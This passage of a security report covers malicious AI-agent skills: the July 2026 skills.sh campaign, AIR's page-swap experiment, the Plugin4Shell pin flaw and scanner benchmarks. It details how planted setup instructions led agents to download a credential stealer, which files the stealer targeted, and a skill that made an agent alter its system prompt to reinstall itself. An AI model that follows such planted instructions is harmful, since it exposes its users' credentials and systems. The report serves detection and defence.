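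Other factors raise the estimate. Attackers choose names and subjects that people search for, so an employee looking for a Google Workspace or cryptocurrency tool in February was more likely to encounter a malicious skill than someone picking a skill at random. The 85 brand impersonations would have been most visible to people looking for those brands. A count taken on one day also misses skills that become malicious later, which can happen with any unreviewed update.

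Popularity can also fail as a safeguard. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of malicious skills reached 1.7 million downloads. The attackers had cloned existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. A simple count of malicious skills treats one that is widely installed the same as one that nobody has downloaded.

The 27% estimate for 200 skills is probably too high for a company that uses a short list of skills from established publishers and reviews each update. It is probably too low for a company whose employees search open registries for whatever they need and accept updates automatically. No published study measures what companies have installed, so a company's own inventory, listing each skill's source and publisher, is a better starting point than any registry-wide average.

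## The skills.sh credential theft of July 2026

In July 2026 an attacker listed copies of genuine skills on skills.sh, left them harmless for six days, and then added instructions that led agents to steal their users' credentials. The registry showed more than 1.7 million installations of the copies. Nobody knows how many people lost anything, but the number is probably far smaller.

The skills imitated those for Paperclip, which coordinates AI agents, and a smaller set imitated those for Browser Use, which lets agents operate a web browser. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, disclosed the campaign on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The fullest account is *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by the company's research team, Zenity Labs. OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious software packages, independently confirms parts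 of it.

### How a listed skill can change

Vercel, a web application hosting company, runs skills.sh. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* calls the site a leaderboard rather than a registry because each skill stays in its author's GitHub repository. A skill appears on the site once people install it with Vercel's command-line tool. The author can still edit the files at any time, and the listing keeps its name, rank and installation count.

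Vercel had planned for malicious skills. It says that Claude reviews each skill after the first installation and again whenever the hash of the skill's folder changes, and that the site hides any skill that looks suspicious. Snyk had also announced that it would scan each new skill installed with the tool. The Paperclip copies still stayed on the site for four weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Paperclip skill files |
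|---|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registers `getpaperclipp.com`, with a double "p", and copies Paperclip's source code to a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai. The real one is paperclipai. | Clean |
| 5 July | skills.sh first shows installations, with 2,264 for one skill. | Clean |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code to the copied Paperclip program. | Clean |
| 11 July | The attacker adds one malicious setup guide in seven places. The skills reach number eight on the site's 24-hour trending list. | Malicious |
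| 13 July | The attacker publishes browser-use-headless, a malicious package, on PyPI. A matching skill directs agents to install it. | Malicious |
| 20 July | The attacker publishes a second package, paperclip-ai, on PyPI. | Malicious |
| 30 July | The attacker makes the copied Paperclip program run malware during its own installation. | Malicious |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices the skills late in the day. | Malicious |
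| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories. | Removed |

Researchers caught the first PyPI package in under two hours and the second within one hour, but the skills stayed listed for three weeks after they turned malicious. On 13 July, OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026) publicly identified `getpaperclipp.com` as the domain to which the first package sent stolen data. The setup guide in the Paperclip skills had already contained that domain for two days. A search of the listed skills for known malicious domains would have found the Paperclip skills 20 days before their removal.

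### From installation to stolen credentials

The main route ran through the setup guide:

1. A user installs one of the look-alike skills, perhaps to plan tasks in Paperclip. Its SKILL.md describes that work accurately and contains no malicious command.
2. If Paperclip is missing, or the user asks the agent to set it up, the skill sends the agent to the setup guide. Some of the skills did this indirectly, by referring the agent to another skill in the family.
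3. The guide presents the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported version and warns against the genuine package. One of its commands downloads a short program from the attacker's server, runs it and deletes it.
4. The program looks for files that hold credentials. It bundles their contents with details of the machine and the user's Git name and email address.
5. It sends the bundle to the attacker's server, to an address ending in "/feedback".

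This route exploited the way harnesses load skills in stages. A reviewer who read only SKILL.md would have found nothing wrong, because the harmful command was in another file in the same folder. The command was in plain text, so a reviewer who opened every file could have seen it. As in the ransomware demonstration, the program that the command downloaded was not in the folder.

Zenity Labs tested the skills by having a live agent run them in an isolated environment. It saw the server deliver the program and the program collect credentials. After the ClawHub campaign, it was unclear whether agents would follow such setup instructions themselves or whether attackers needed a person to follow them. This test is better evidence that agents will, though Zenity Labs does not report which models it used or how often they followed the instructions.

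The attacker could also infect machines whose agents had never opened the setup guide. The copied Paperclip program fetched the malware when someone used certain functions and, from 30 July, also during installation. The Python packages contained their own version of the stealer, which ran when another program loaded the packages.

### What the program looked for

The program checked 127 locations on a Mac or Linux machine and 108 on Windows. They included:

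- SSH keys and Git logins
- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services
- settings for Kubernetes and Docker, which run software in containers
- tokens for publishing packages on npm and PyPI
- logins for databases and for tools that set up servers automatically
- ".env" files and the files that configure a user's command line.

According to OSV, the first Python package also copied every environment variable, which is where automated build systems often keep their secrets.

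This attacker wanted access to the systems that developers build and run. A stolen publishing token, for example, could let the attacker add malware to a package the victim maintains, although Zenity Labs reports no case of this. The published list of locations contains no browser passwords or cryptocurrency wallets, the main targets of the ClawHub malware. The theft also needed no fake password prompt, because the program ran with the user's access.

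### Traces on the network and the machine

The clearest evidence is in network logs. A request to `getpaperclipp.com` or one of its subdomains suggests that the malware was active, and data sent to the "/feedback" address suggests that credentials left the machine. Zenity Labs also lists four IP addresses, but advises using them only together with the domain name and the date.

Traces on the machine are less reliable. The Python packages and the automatic installer left a marker called .paperclip_ai in the user's home folder. The copied Paperclip program left a file called .tsbuildinfo in its working folder, but ordinary TypeScript tools also create files with that name. Zenity Labs lists no marker for the main route through the setup guide, which deleted the downloaded program after running it. Finding nothing on the disk is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. If the harness keeps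 session records, they may show the command.

The installation tool's lock file can show who was exposed. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, it records where each skill came from and a hash that changes whenever any file in the skill's folder changes. An entry for getpaperclipai/paperclip means that someone installed the look-alike. For skills installed across the whole machine, GitHub calculates the hash, so it will not match the three SHA-256 hashes that Zenity Labs published. To check whether the copy is malicious, a responder can compute the SHA-256 hash of the setup guide, setup-installation.md, and compare it with those three.

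Responders should also avoid confusing the skills.sh theft with a separate npm campaign from the same month. OSV's *MAL-2026-6947* (2026) describes fake Paperclip packages that a different account published there.

### What 1.7 million installations means

The registry counts installations, not people. According to skills.sh's *Privacy*, the command-line tool reports the skill's name, the agent, the approximate time and a short fingerprint derived partly from the user's IP address. The site uses the fingerprint to remove duplicates within the same hour and then discards it, so someone who installs the same skill on Monday and Tuesday counts twice.

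Adding up the counters for a family of skills inflates the figure further, because one command can install several skills at once and add an installation to each counter. The 1.7 million is the total for all the Paperclip copies, some of which had counts near 300,000. On 11 July the trending list showed six skills from the family. If everyone had installed all six, 1.7 million would represent about 283,000 installations of the set, and fewer people than that if some installed it more than once.

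Some of the installations may also have been fake. Vercel saw people trying to inflate their counts within days of the site's launch, and it built an AI system to look for signs of this. One sign is a new skill from an unknown repository that enters the top ten without discussion elsewhere. The Paperclip copies reached number eight when their repository was nine days old. That could mean that an attacker inflated the count or that users mistook the copies for the real skills, and Zenity Labs does not say which.

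The count leaves out installations on automated build systems, which the tool does not report, according to its documentation on Mintlify. It would also miss installations by users who turned reporting off and copies taken directly from GitHub. Leaving out build systems matters because they hold many of the secrets this program targeted.

Installing a skill also did not necessarily lead to theft. A user who already had the genuine Paperclip might never have triggered the setup guide. Anyone who installed a skill before 11 July received a clean copy, which became dangerous only if they updated it. The tool's update command fetches the latest version from the source and, by default, asks the user to confirm.

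News reports put more weight on this waiting period than the dates support. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* says that the attackers waited for downloads to pile up before making the skills malicious, but they waited only six days. If installations had arrived at a steady rate from 5 July to 1 August, nearly four-fifths would have come after the change. So most people who installed the skills probably received the malicious version from the start, under a listing that had gained its rank while the files were clean.

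### What is known about victims

Zenity Labs says it does not know how many victims there were, and it names none. The best evidence of successful theft is OSV's record for the first Python package, which states that the attacker "quickly validated" the stolen credentials. Hacktron's *paperclip-ai @0.1.1* (2026), a copy of the OSV record for the second package, says the same. Neither record identifies the owners of the credentials, and a researcher may have planted them as bait. The records do show that someone checked the stolen credentials soon after they arrived, so a victim may have had little time to change them.

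Some of the publicity treated installations as victims. TechRadar ran the 1.7 million figure under a headline about malicious skills "hitting more victims than ever", although its article said the number of victims was unknown. Zenity made a similar mistake with another skill. *Your Skills Might Be Working For Someone Else*, a page promoting Zenity's scanner, says the skill "reached 250,000 machines", but that figure counts installations. The skill went undetected for several months, according to Zenity's press release, so it was not one of the July copies.

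### Removal, and what stayed behind

Zenity reported the campaign to Vercel and to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Within 12 hours, both had removed the reported skills, listings and repositories, which stopped further installations and updates from those sources.

Any installed copy of a malicious skill remains until someone removes it by hand, and it can still send an agent to the attacker's server. Zenity Labs warns that copied instructions may also remain in other repositories and in sites that collect skills. It observed the server between 16 and 21 July and does not say whether it has since been shut down. It advises organisations to block the server's domain.

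Deleting the skill is not enough if the malware has run. Zenity Labs advises treating both the agent and its machine as compromised if either the stealer or the program that fetches it ran from a malicious version. If someone only installed or used the skill, the team should treat this as an exposure and investigate. If the team cannot rule out that the malware ran, it should replace every credential the malware could have reached. Many teams will be unable to rule this out, because the program that fetches the stealer deleted itself. These are only the first steps in a full response.

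Zenity (2026) also reports finding skills that would be harder to remove, including one that directed the agent to change its system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Zenity does not connect this skill with the July campaign.

### Zenity's scanning service

Zenity launched a free scanning service, AI Total, on the day it published the research, and announced $125 million in new investment the same week. AI Total offers the kind of test that Zenity Labs ran on the Paperclip skills, using fake credentials as bait. Zenity argues that tools that only read a skill's files miss attacks that appear when the skill runs.

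The July campaign supports this argument only in part. The program was on the attacker's server, but the command that fetched it was readable and resembled patterns that Vercel had said its reviewer flags, including encoded content that the agent decodes and runs. It is not known whether Vercel's system failed to review the new version or reviewed it and passed it. A test like Zenity's is also limited, because it has to get the agent to start setting up Paperclip before anything harmful happens.

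### Approving a version instead of a skill

The threat model of Li and colleagues already assumed that an attacker could change a skill after people had installed it, and the July campaign is a real case of this. A reviewer who examined the Paperclip copies on 10 July would have correctly judged the skill files clean. A day later the skills were malicious but had the same names and a place on the trending list. A skill's age, popularity and clean first review reflect its earlier versions, so they are weak evidence that the next one is safe.

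In its threat model, an organisation should therefore treat every update as a new crossing of the trust boundary. In practice, this means approving one version of a skill, identified by its hash, fixing installations to that version (called pinning), and reviewing any change to the folder before staff receive it. Vercel's tool has recently made this easier. Releasebot's *skills Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists support in the 2 November release for frozen lock files, which normally hold an installation to the recorded versions.

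Pinning would have protected people who installed the clean version, but not someone who arrived on 15 July, trusted the skill's ranking and pinned the malicious version. That person needed to read the setup guide or notice that the publisher was getpaperclipai, not paperclipai. Following a link from the real project's site would have avoided the look-alike. Pinning also has no effect on material that a skill fetches from elsewhere each time it runs.

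Look-alike skills have continued to appear on skills.sh. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that on 29 November the site still listed a fake version of a popular skill called ponytail. The security company AIR had reported three days earlier that the fake installed a trojan on Windows. Apart from the malware, it worked like the original, and its listing showed passes from three security scanners.

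## Approved skills that later ran something else

Even when an organisation approves and pins one version of a skill, an agent may run something the reviewer has never seen. In June 2026, the security company AIR described a skill whose files could stay as approved because the harmful instructions were on a web page that AIR could change. In September, it disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that could make four coding agents install unreviewed files while reporting the approved version. AIR sells a managed registry of agent add-ons, so it has a commercial interest in both findings.

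### The brand-landingpage experiment

AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, offered to interview users about their brand and then build them a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The subject suited people who don't write software and were unlikely to read a skill's files.

According to The Hacker News, AIR first tried to make the skill look trustworthy. It proposed adding the skill to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared alongside stars that users had given the repository before the skill was added. AIR also tested the skill against scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh, and all of them marked it safe. An Instagram advertisement then brought it to marketers, salespeople and designers.

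The skill needed a software kit for Stitch and told the agent to install it by following online documentation. The links used a domain that AIR owned, and at first they led to Google's genuine documentation. Once the skill was widely installed, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

### What the review covered

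The scanners examined SKILL.md and the other files in the package, but not the linked web page. A reviewer who opened the link before the change would have read genuine documentation.

Hoppe (2026) argues in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that the instructions in the file also looked ordinary. They told the agent to treat the documentation as the "ground truth", install the kit if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. An honest author might write all of this for a new tool that changes often. Only the address was false, because the links pointed to `stitch-design.ai`, while Google hosts Stitch at `stitch.withgoogle.com`.

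The same ordinary instructions made the later change more effective. They gave the agent a reason to trust the page over anything it already knew about Stitch and to finish the installation without asking the user.

This skill was harder to catch than the Paperclip copies on skills.sh because no file in its folder contained a download command. A scanner could flag every link to an outside page, but most of the alarms would probably be false because many harmless skills have such links.

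### How strong the evidence is

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them from the email addresses the script sent back. This is a better measure than the installation counts on skills.sh, because each message means the script ran on somebody's machine. But the total depends on how AIR counted people who ran the skill twice, people with several agents, and security researchers testing it.

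Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the number. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* advises scepticism, noting that AIR ended its report by promoting its own registry. AIR has since described the result in stronger terms, saying in *Plugin4Shell*, its September disclosure, that it "seized control of over 26,000 agents". The script collected an email address. A different script could have read files or reached internal systems where an agent's access allowed it, but AIR did not test how far that access went.

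The weakness exists whether or not AIR's figure is right. Three weeks before AIR published, the security firm Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. It concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep revising a skill until it passes. Criminals had also already used outside pages, as in the later ClawHub skills that contained only a link.

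AIR's experiment adds evidence on how such a skill might reach office workers. An advertisement and a borrowed star count apparently persuaded marketers and designers to install a stranger's skill, even if the true number is far below 26,000.

### What an outsider could still check in September

Hoppe examined the public traces on 23 September, three months after AIR's report of 22 June. The skill's SKILL.md was still available in the GitHub repository wshobson/agents, with its setup instructions and both links intact. GitHub also still showed AIR's proposal to add the skill and the maintainers' review of it.

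These records confirm that the skill existed, that a real repository accepted it, and that its text sends agents to a domain that isn't Google's. AIR's account is the only evidence of what the page contained in June and how many agents ran the script.

Installed copies of the skill will keep sending agents to `stitch-design.ai`, and whoever controls that domain decides what they find there. If AIR ever gives up the domain, a criminal could register it and gain that control over the remaining installations. Organisations can search their installed skills for the address and remove any that contain it.

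### Listing what a skill points to

A reviewer can deal with this kind of skill by listing everything outside the folder that the agent will read, install or use. For brand-landingpage, the list would have been short:

| What the skill refers to | What the agent does with it | What the reviewer should note |
|---|---|---|
| Installation documentation on `stitch-design.ai` | Follows it to install software | The domain is not Google's, and its owner can change the page at any time |
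| Design documentation on the same domain | Uses it as guidance | The same owner controls it |
| The latest version of the Stitch software kit | Installs it, usually for the whole machine | The skill fixes no version, and the outside page determines what the agent installs |
| A key for the Stitch service | Checks that the key is present and makes a test call | Software installed from the outside page could read the key |

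The first line would have been enough to reject the skill, because it showed that a stranger controlled the instructions for installing a Google product. The reviewer didn't need to prove that the page was malicious.

Many legitimate skills will also have entries on such a list. If the agent only needs a few pages of documentation, the reviewer can copy them into the skill's folder and delete the link. The reviewer then approves the pages along with the rest of the skill. If the skill installs software, it should name the exact package and version from the official source. If the agent must read a live page, it should ask the user before installing or running anything that the page recommends.

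A reviewer can also save a copy of each outside page and compare it with the live version later to detect changes. Documentation often changes for innocent reasons, so somebody has to read the differences. The pages may also link to others, so a list of only the pages that the skill links to directly can miss the one that contains the commands.

### How pinning and hash checks work

Pinning works because the same contents always produce the same hash, while even a small change produces a completely different one. Here are two sentences that differ by one letter, with hashes computed by a method called SHA-1:

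| Text | Hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | `2fd4e1c67a2d28fced849ee1bb76e7391b93eb12` |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | `de9f2c7fd25e1b3afad3e85a0bd17d9b100db4b3` |

Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, commonly identifies commits by 40-character hashes. A commit is a saved snapshot of a project, and its hash depends on all the files in the snapshot. When a reviewer approves a commit, the registry can store a pin, which is a record of the commit's hash beside the repository's address.

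Suppose the approved commit's hash begins with `2fd4`. After requesting that commit and downloading the files, the harness has to determine which commit it received and compare the two hashes. If they match, the files are the ones the reviewer read. If the downloaded commit's hash begins with `de9f`, the harness should stop the installation. Without this comparison, the pin only records which commit the harness requested.

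Many installations have no pin. In guidance on Claude Code plugins, Red Hat (2026) warns that updates arrive without a fixed version or a hash. Someone who repeats an installation gets whatever the repository's main version contains at that moment.

A hash check would not have caught the brand-landingpage skill, because its files never changed.

### The check that four agents left out

Plugin4Shell affected plugins, which are packages that can contain skills and other agent add-ons. Many people get skills this way, and wshobson/agents distributes brand-landingpage inside a plugin.

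AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the approved commit but did not check which commit they had received. Git can look up code by its hash or by a name chosen by a person. The owner of a plugin's repository could exploit this ambiguity to make a request for the approved commit return other code. Gemini CLI had a related weakness at a different installation step. In the example above, the registry and the harness would both show `2fd4`, while the files on the disk belonged to `de9f`.

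According to Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the fix is one line of code that checks which commit is on the disk and stops if it differs from the pin. The vendors' instructions gave users no reason to suspect that this check was missing. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out that GitHub's reference guide for Copilot's command-line tool describes a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in the repository.

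### Which installations were at risk

An attacker first needed control of the plugin's repository. A dishonest author would have it already, and others could get it by stealing a maintainer's account or taking over a repository that changed hands. By AIR's own count, its earlier research found 925 skills in use whose repositories had been open to takeover, affecting 134,000 agents.

AIR calls Plugin4Shell a "zero-click" flaw, meaning that the attack requires no action from a victim who already has the plugin installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*), so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without the user approving anything.

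The "millions of agents" in AIR's headline reflects how widely people use the four affected products and is not a count of attacks. Fewer installations may have been at risk. According to AIR, a registry could block the main form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on services that reject the misleading names, which in practice means GitHub. A pinned plugin hosted on GitHub was therefore probably safe from that form, and many skills and plugins are hosted there, including everything listed on skills.sh. This protection did not cover plugins on other hosts, which the agents also support, or Gemini CLI, which had a weakness that the restriction would not have fixed.

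Plugin4Shell mattered most to organisations that had reviewed and pinned their plugins. They had reason to believe that later changes could not reach their staff, and might have stopped looking for them. The flaw added little risk for unpinned plugins, which their owners can already change at any time.

### When each product was fixed

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told all four vendors in June, and published its disclosure on 17 September. On 27 September, Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

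| Product | First fixed version | Date of the fix | What the vendor made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | 16 June 2026 | Release notes that do not mention the flaw |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Between 25 July and 5 August 2026 | A line in the changelog: "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | None as of 27 September 2026 | – | No changelog entry describing the missing check |
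| Gemini CLI | None planned | – | A move to a replacement product, Antigravity CLI, for most users |

The dates for Codex come from the releases before and after the fix. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.146.0-alpha.9* (2026) lists a preview of the fixed version on 25 July. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026) dates the next release to 5 August. AIR confirmed on 12 August that the fix worked.

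Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Anyone still using it therefore has to move to another agent or stop relying on its pins.

Copilot's release notes, *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0*, list the ability to pin plugins to an exact commit as a new feature. The notes don't mention Copilot checking the downloaded files against the pin, though a hurried reader could assume that it does.

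Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, the public identifier that security tools use to recognise a known flaw. Without a CVE number, these tools may not warn about an old copy of Claude Code or Codex, so administrators have to compare the installed version with the table. Claude Code's release notes would not have helped either, since their nine entries covered matters such as scrolling and dropped connections.

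Without advisories, AIR is the main source on how the attack worked. OpenAI's changelog also supports the claim that the flaw was real, because it describes adding the check that AIR said was missing. The claim that Claude Code version 2.1.179 contains the fix depends on AIR's report that Anthropic confirmed it.

### Checking the installed copy

Plugin4Shell shows why a reviewer should verify the downloaded files instead of relying on the version that the harness reports. The reviewer can compare the commit on disk with the approved one, or hash the files directly, which works even for a skill that did not come from Git.

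*Agent Supply Chain Integrity*, a skill in GitHub's awesome-copilot collection, follows the second method. It saves a list of SHA-256 hashes, one for every file in a plugin's folder. Recomputing the hashes later shows whether any file has changed. The comparison should also check for missing or new files, because an attacker can add a script without changing the approved files.

The reviewer should make this list from the copy they actually read. If they make it from an installation that an attacker has already altered, the altered files will pass every later check. The list should also be stored where the agent cannot change it. Otherwise, a malicious skill could change a file and then update the list to match.

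Updating the harness may not repair plugins it installed earlier. A team that used pinned plugins in Claude Code before June, or in Codex before August, can compare the installed files with the approved commits, or delete the plugins and reinstall them with a patched version of the harness.

A hash mismatch is a reason to stop using the skill and find out what changed. If the cause is a legitimate update, the reviewer should compare the old and new files and list the outside references again, because an update can add links as well as commands. Some changes call for a new review even when every hash matches. For example, the contents of an outside page may have changed, or someone new may control a domain or the repository that supplies updates.

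## What scanners and models catch in tests

Tests published in 2026 suggest that an organisation can only partly rely on scanners to reject malicious skills, or on models to refuse to follow them. Organisations may hope to rely on them because reading every file in a skill, and every page it links to, takes time. In a comparison of 12 scanner set-ups, the one that caught the most malicious skills (98.4%) also flagged 23% of the harmless ones. In a separate test, agents given malicious skill material behaved unsafely in 15.5% to 50.3% of cases, depending on the model and the harness.

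### Three ways to scan a skill

The simplest scanners use pattern matching to search a skill's files for signs of danger, such as a command that downloads and runs a program, or a path to a file of private keys. This takes less than a second per skill and gives the same result every time. But pattern matching cannot determine why a command is there, and an honest installer may use the same command as a malicious one.

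Other scanners ask a language model to read the instructions and scripts and decide whether they suit the skill's stated purpose. A model can recognise, for example, that a skill for editing presentations has no good reason to upload them to an unknown server. This method is slower; *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured average times of 7 to 97 seconds per skill.

A scanner's results also depend on which model it uses. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, with five models on the same 117 malicious skills. The scanner caught 94% with GPT-5.4 but only 61.5% with GPT-OSS-120B. A detection rate therefore means little unless the vendor names the model used.

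A scanner can also run the skill in a sandbox, an isolated test environment like the one Liu and colleagues used. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had an agent try each skill for up to five minutes, skipping dangerous steps but recording them. A sandbox gives direct evidence of a skill's behaviour, but only for the steps the agent reaches.

### How 12 scanner set-ups performed

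*MalSkillBench* contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The malicious skills comprise the 703 real attacks from ClawHub, 27 samples from scanners' own test suites and 3,214 skills that the researchers generated with an AI model. They generated so many because most of the real attacks used the same false-prerequisite trick. The generated skills cover 108 combinations of attack method, goal and hiding place.

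A coding agent ran each generated skill in a sandbox. The researchers kept a skill only if system records showed the harmful behaviour, a second AI model was confident that it had occurred, or the agent noticed and refused the malicious instructions. Some of the attacks they kept therefore never worked on the test agent. For the harmless skills, the researchers used the most downloaded ones on ClawHub and relied on the registry's own screening to label them harmless.

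These are the results for seven of the 12 set-ups:

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | Patterns and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (with model) | Patterns and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Patterns | 84.0% | 63.6% |
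| Cisco Skill Scanner (without model) | Patterns | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Patterns | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

No set-up caught most of the malicious skills without also flagging many harmless ones, because harmless ones also often install helper programs, run commands and ask for access tokens.

The choice of test skills can reverse the ranking. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real attacks, far more than its 21.6% overall, because most of those attacks delivered conventional malware. It caught three of the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly. A vendor can therefore report a high detection rate by testing on a single campaign, even if its scanner misses most other attacks.

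Pairing tools did not remove the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. The researchers combined scanners built for software packages with detectors built for prompt injection. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, the pairs that caught nearly all attacks also flagged most harmless skills. When both tools had to agree, the pairs with few false alarms missed most attacks.

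### Which attacks scanners miss

Scanners do worst on attacks contained entirely in a skill's written instructions. In the same tests, AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. Cisco's scanner without a model caught 46.9% and 18.7%, respectively. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner with a model each caught about a third of the skills with instructions to put biased or false content in the agent's answers.

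Sentry's full scanner was the exception, catching 97.6% of the instruction-only attacks. The detailed results in *MalSkillBench* do not support its abstract's claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on such attacks.

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, tested how far a scanner can get without a language model. Their tool combines five checks:

- dangerous keywords and commands
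- text with the unusual statistics of encoded data
- a path by which credentials could reach the network
- unusual combinations of software libraries
- differences between what the skill declares and what its code does.

They tested it on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they had made by inserting attacks into real skills. It caught 62.4% of the malicious skills, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 96 harmless ones (5%). The results varied widely by type of attack:

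| Type of attack | Caught | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an outsider | 26 | 28 |
| Code hidden inside other data | 26 | 28 |
| Prompt injection | 5 | 12 |
| Running a script from a remote server | 8 | 29 |
| Destroying the user's files | 0 | 11 |

The samples are small, but the reason for the zero score is clear. A skill that deletes a user's projects uses the same commands as one that deletes temporary files, and the tool cannot identify which files matter. The low score for remote scripts is more worrying in practice because the Paperclip copies on skills.sh used them.

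Chen and colleagues also scanned the SKILL.md files of 138,133 public skills, and the tool flagged 2,414. They read the highest-scoring ones and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as skills for testing a company's defences. A team that reviews flagged skills from the highest score down may therefore spend its first hours on legitimate ones.

Researchers have also got malicious skills past current scanners, as AIR did. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work showing that skills that each pass a scan can still cause harm in combination.

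### Giving the model better evidence

Scanners improve when the language model receives selected evidence along with the files. SkillLite, the tool built by Ou and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. Pattern matching collects the suspicious passages from every file, with the text around them.
2. A small language model reads SKILL.md and lists what a skill with that purpose would need to do.
3. The same model judges whether each suspicious action is necessary for that purpose.

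A skill that publishes websites, for example, needs network access, but one that formats documents probably doesn't. The model runs on a single graphics processor, so an organisation can check private skills without sending them to an outside service.

On the *MalSkillBench* collection, SkillLite caught 86.9% of malicious skills and flagged 5.1% of harmless ones. The same small model without SkillLite caught 47.4% of the malicious skills. The gap was wider on the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed in public registries. SkillLite caught 73.7% of them and flagged 4.8% of the harmless skills, while the model alone caught six.

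SkillLite's developers ran this comparison, and their own tool missed about 41 real attacks. AI-Infra-Guard caught more (87.3%), but it flagged 16.7% of harmless skills and took nearly five times as long. According to Ou and colleagues, SkillLite mostly missed skills whose risky actions seemed to fit their stated purpose.

A sandbox record can supply some of what the files don't show. Truong-Le and colleagues gave one AI system different kinds of evidence about the same 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

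| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill files only | 54 | 21 |
| Files and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| Files, pattern matches and sandbox record | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record made the largest difference, cutting false alarms from 21 to five while raising detection. With pattern matches but no sandbox record, the system flagged skills so sparingly that it caught only about half as many attacks as before. The measured false-alarm rate was 8%, but the test included only 60 harmless skills, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 18%.

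### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 0.16% of skills are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and that a scanner catches 97% of them and wrongly flags 2% of harmless skills. The last two rates are illustrative, and better than any scanner in these tests achieved together. Out of 100,000 skills, the scanner would produce these results:

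| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 155 | 5 | 160 |
| Harmless | 1,997 | 97,843 | 99,840 |

There are about 13 false alarms for each true one, because 2% of a very large group is much more than 97% of a very small one. If *p* is the malicious share, *d* the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags, the number of false alarms for each true one is:

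*f*(1 − *p*) / (*d* × *p*)

If the same 0.16% of skills were malicious and the scanners performed as they did on the *MalSkillBench* collection, Sentry's full scanner would raise about 149 false alarms for each true one, and SkillLite about 37. VirusTotal would raise only three, but it would miss nearly four out of five attacks.

An alarm from the illustrative scanner means there is about a 7% chance that the skill is malicious. That justifies reading the skill, but it is weak grounds for accusing its author or treating a laptop as compromised. A company that scans 1,000 skills would expect about 20 false alarms and one or two true ones. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take roughly seven hours. A registry with 100,000 skills would need over 700 hours. Reviewers who have just dismissed a dozen false alarms may also give the next alarm less attention.

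A pass is more informative in this example. It reduces the chance that a skill is malicious from about one in 600 to about one in 20,000, unless the attacker designed the skill to pass that scanner.

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues collected 66,157 skills from ClawHub, and their own scanner flagged 2,473. After running and reading the flagged skills, they confirmed 627 as malicious, which left about three unconfirmed alarms for each malicious skill. Two accounts had published 552 of the 627, and without them there would have been about 25 unconfirmed alarms for each malicious skill.

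A scanner's false-alarm rate can also rise on skills unlike those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on labelled skills from some public collections and tested it on skills from others. It caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. A company's internal skills may differ just as much from the public ones used to train a scanner. Before relying on a scanner, a security team can run it on skills the team has already reviewed and count the false alarms.

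### Whether agents follow malicious skills

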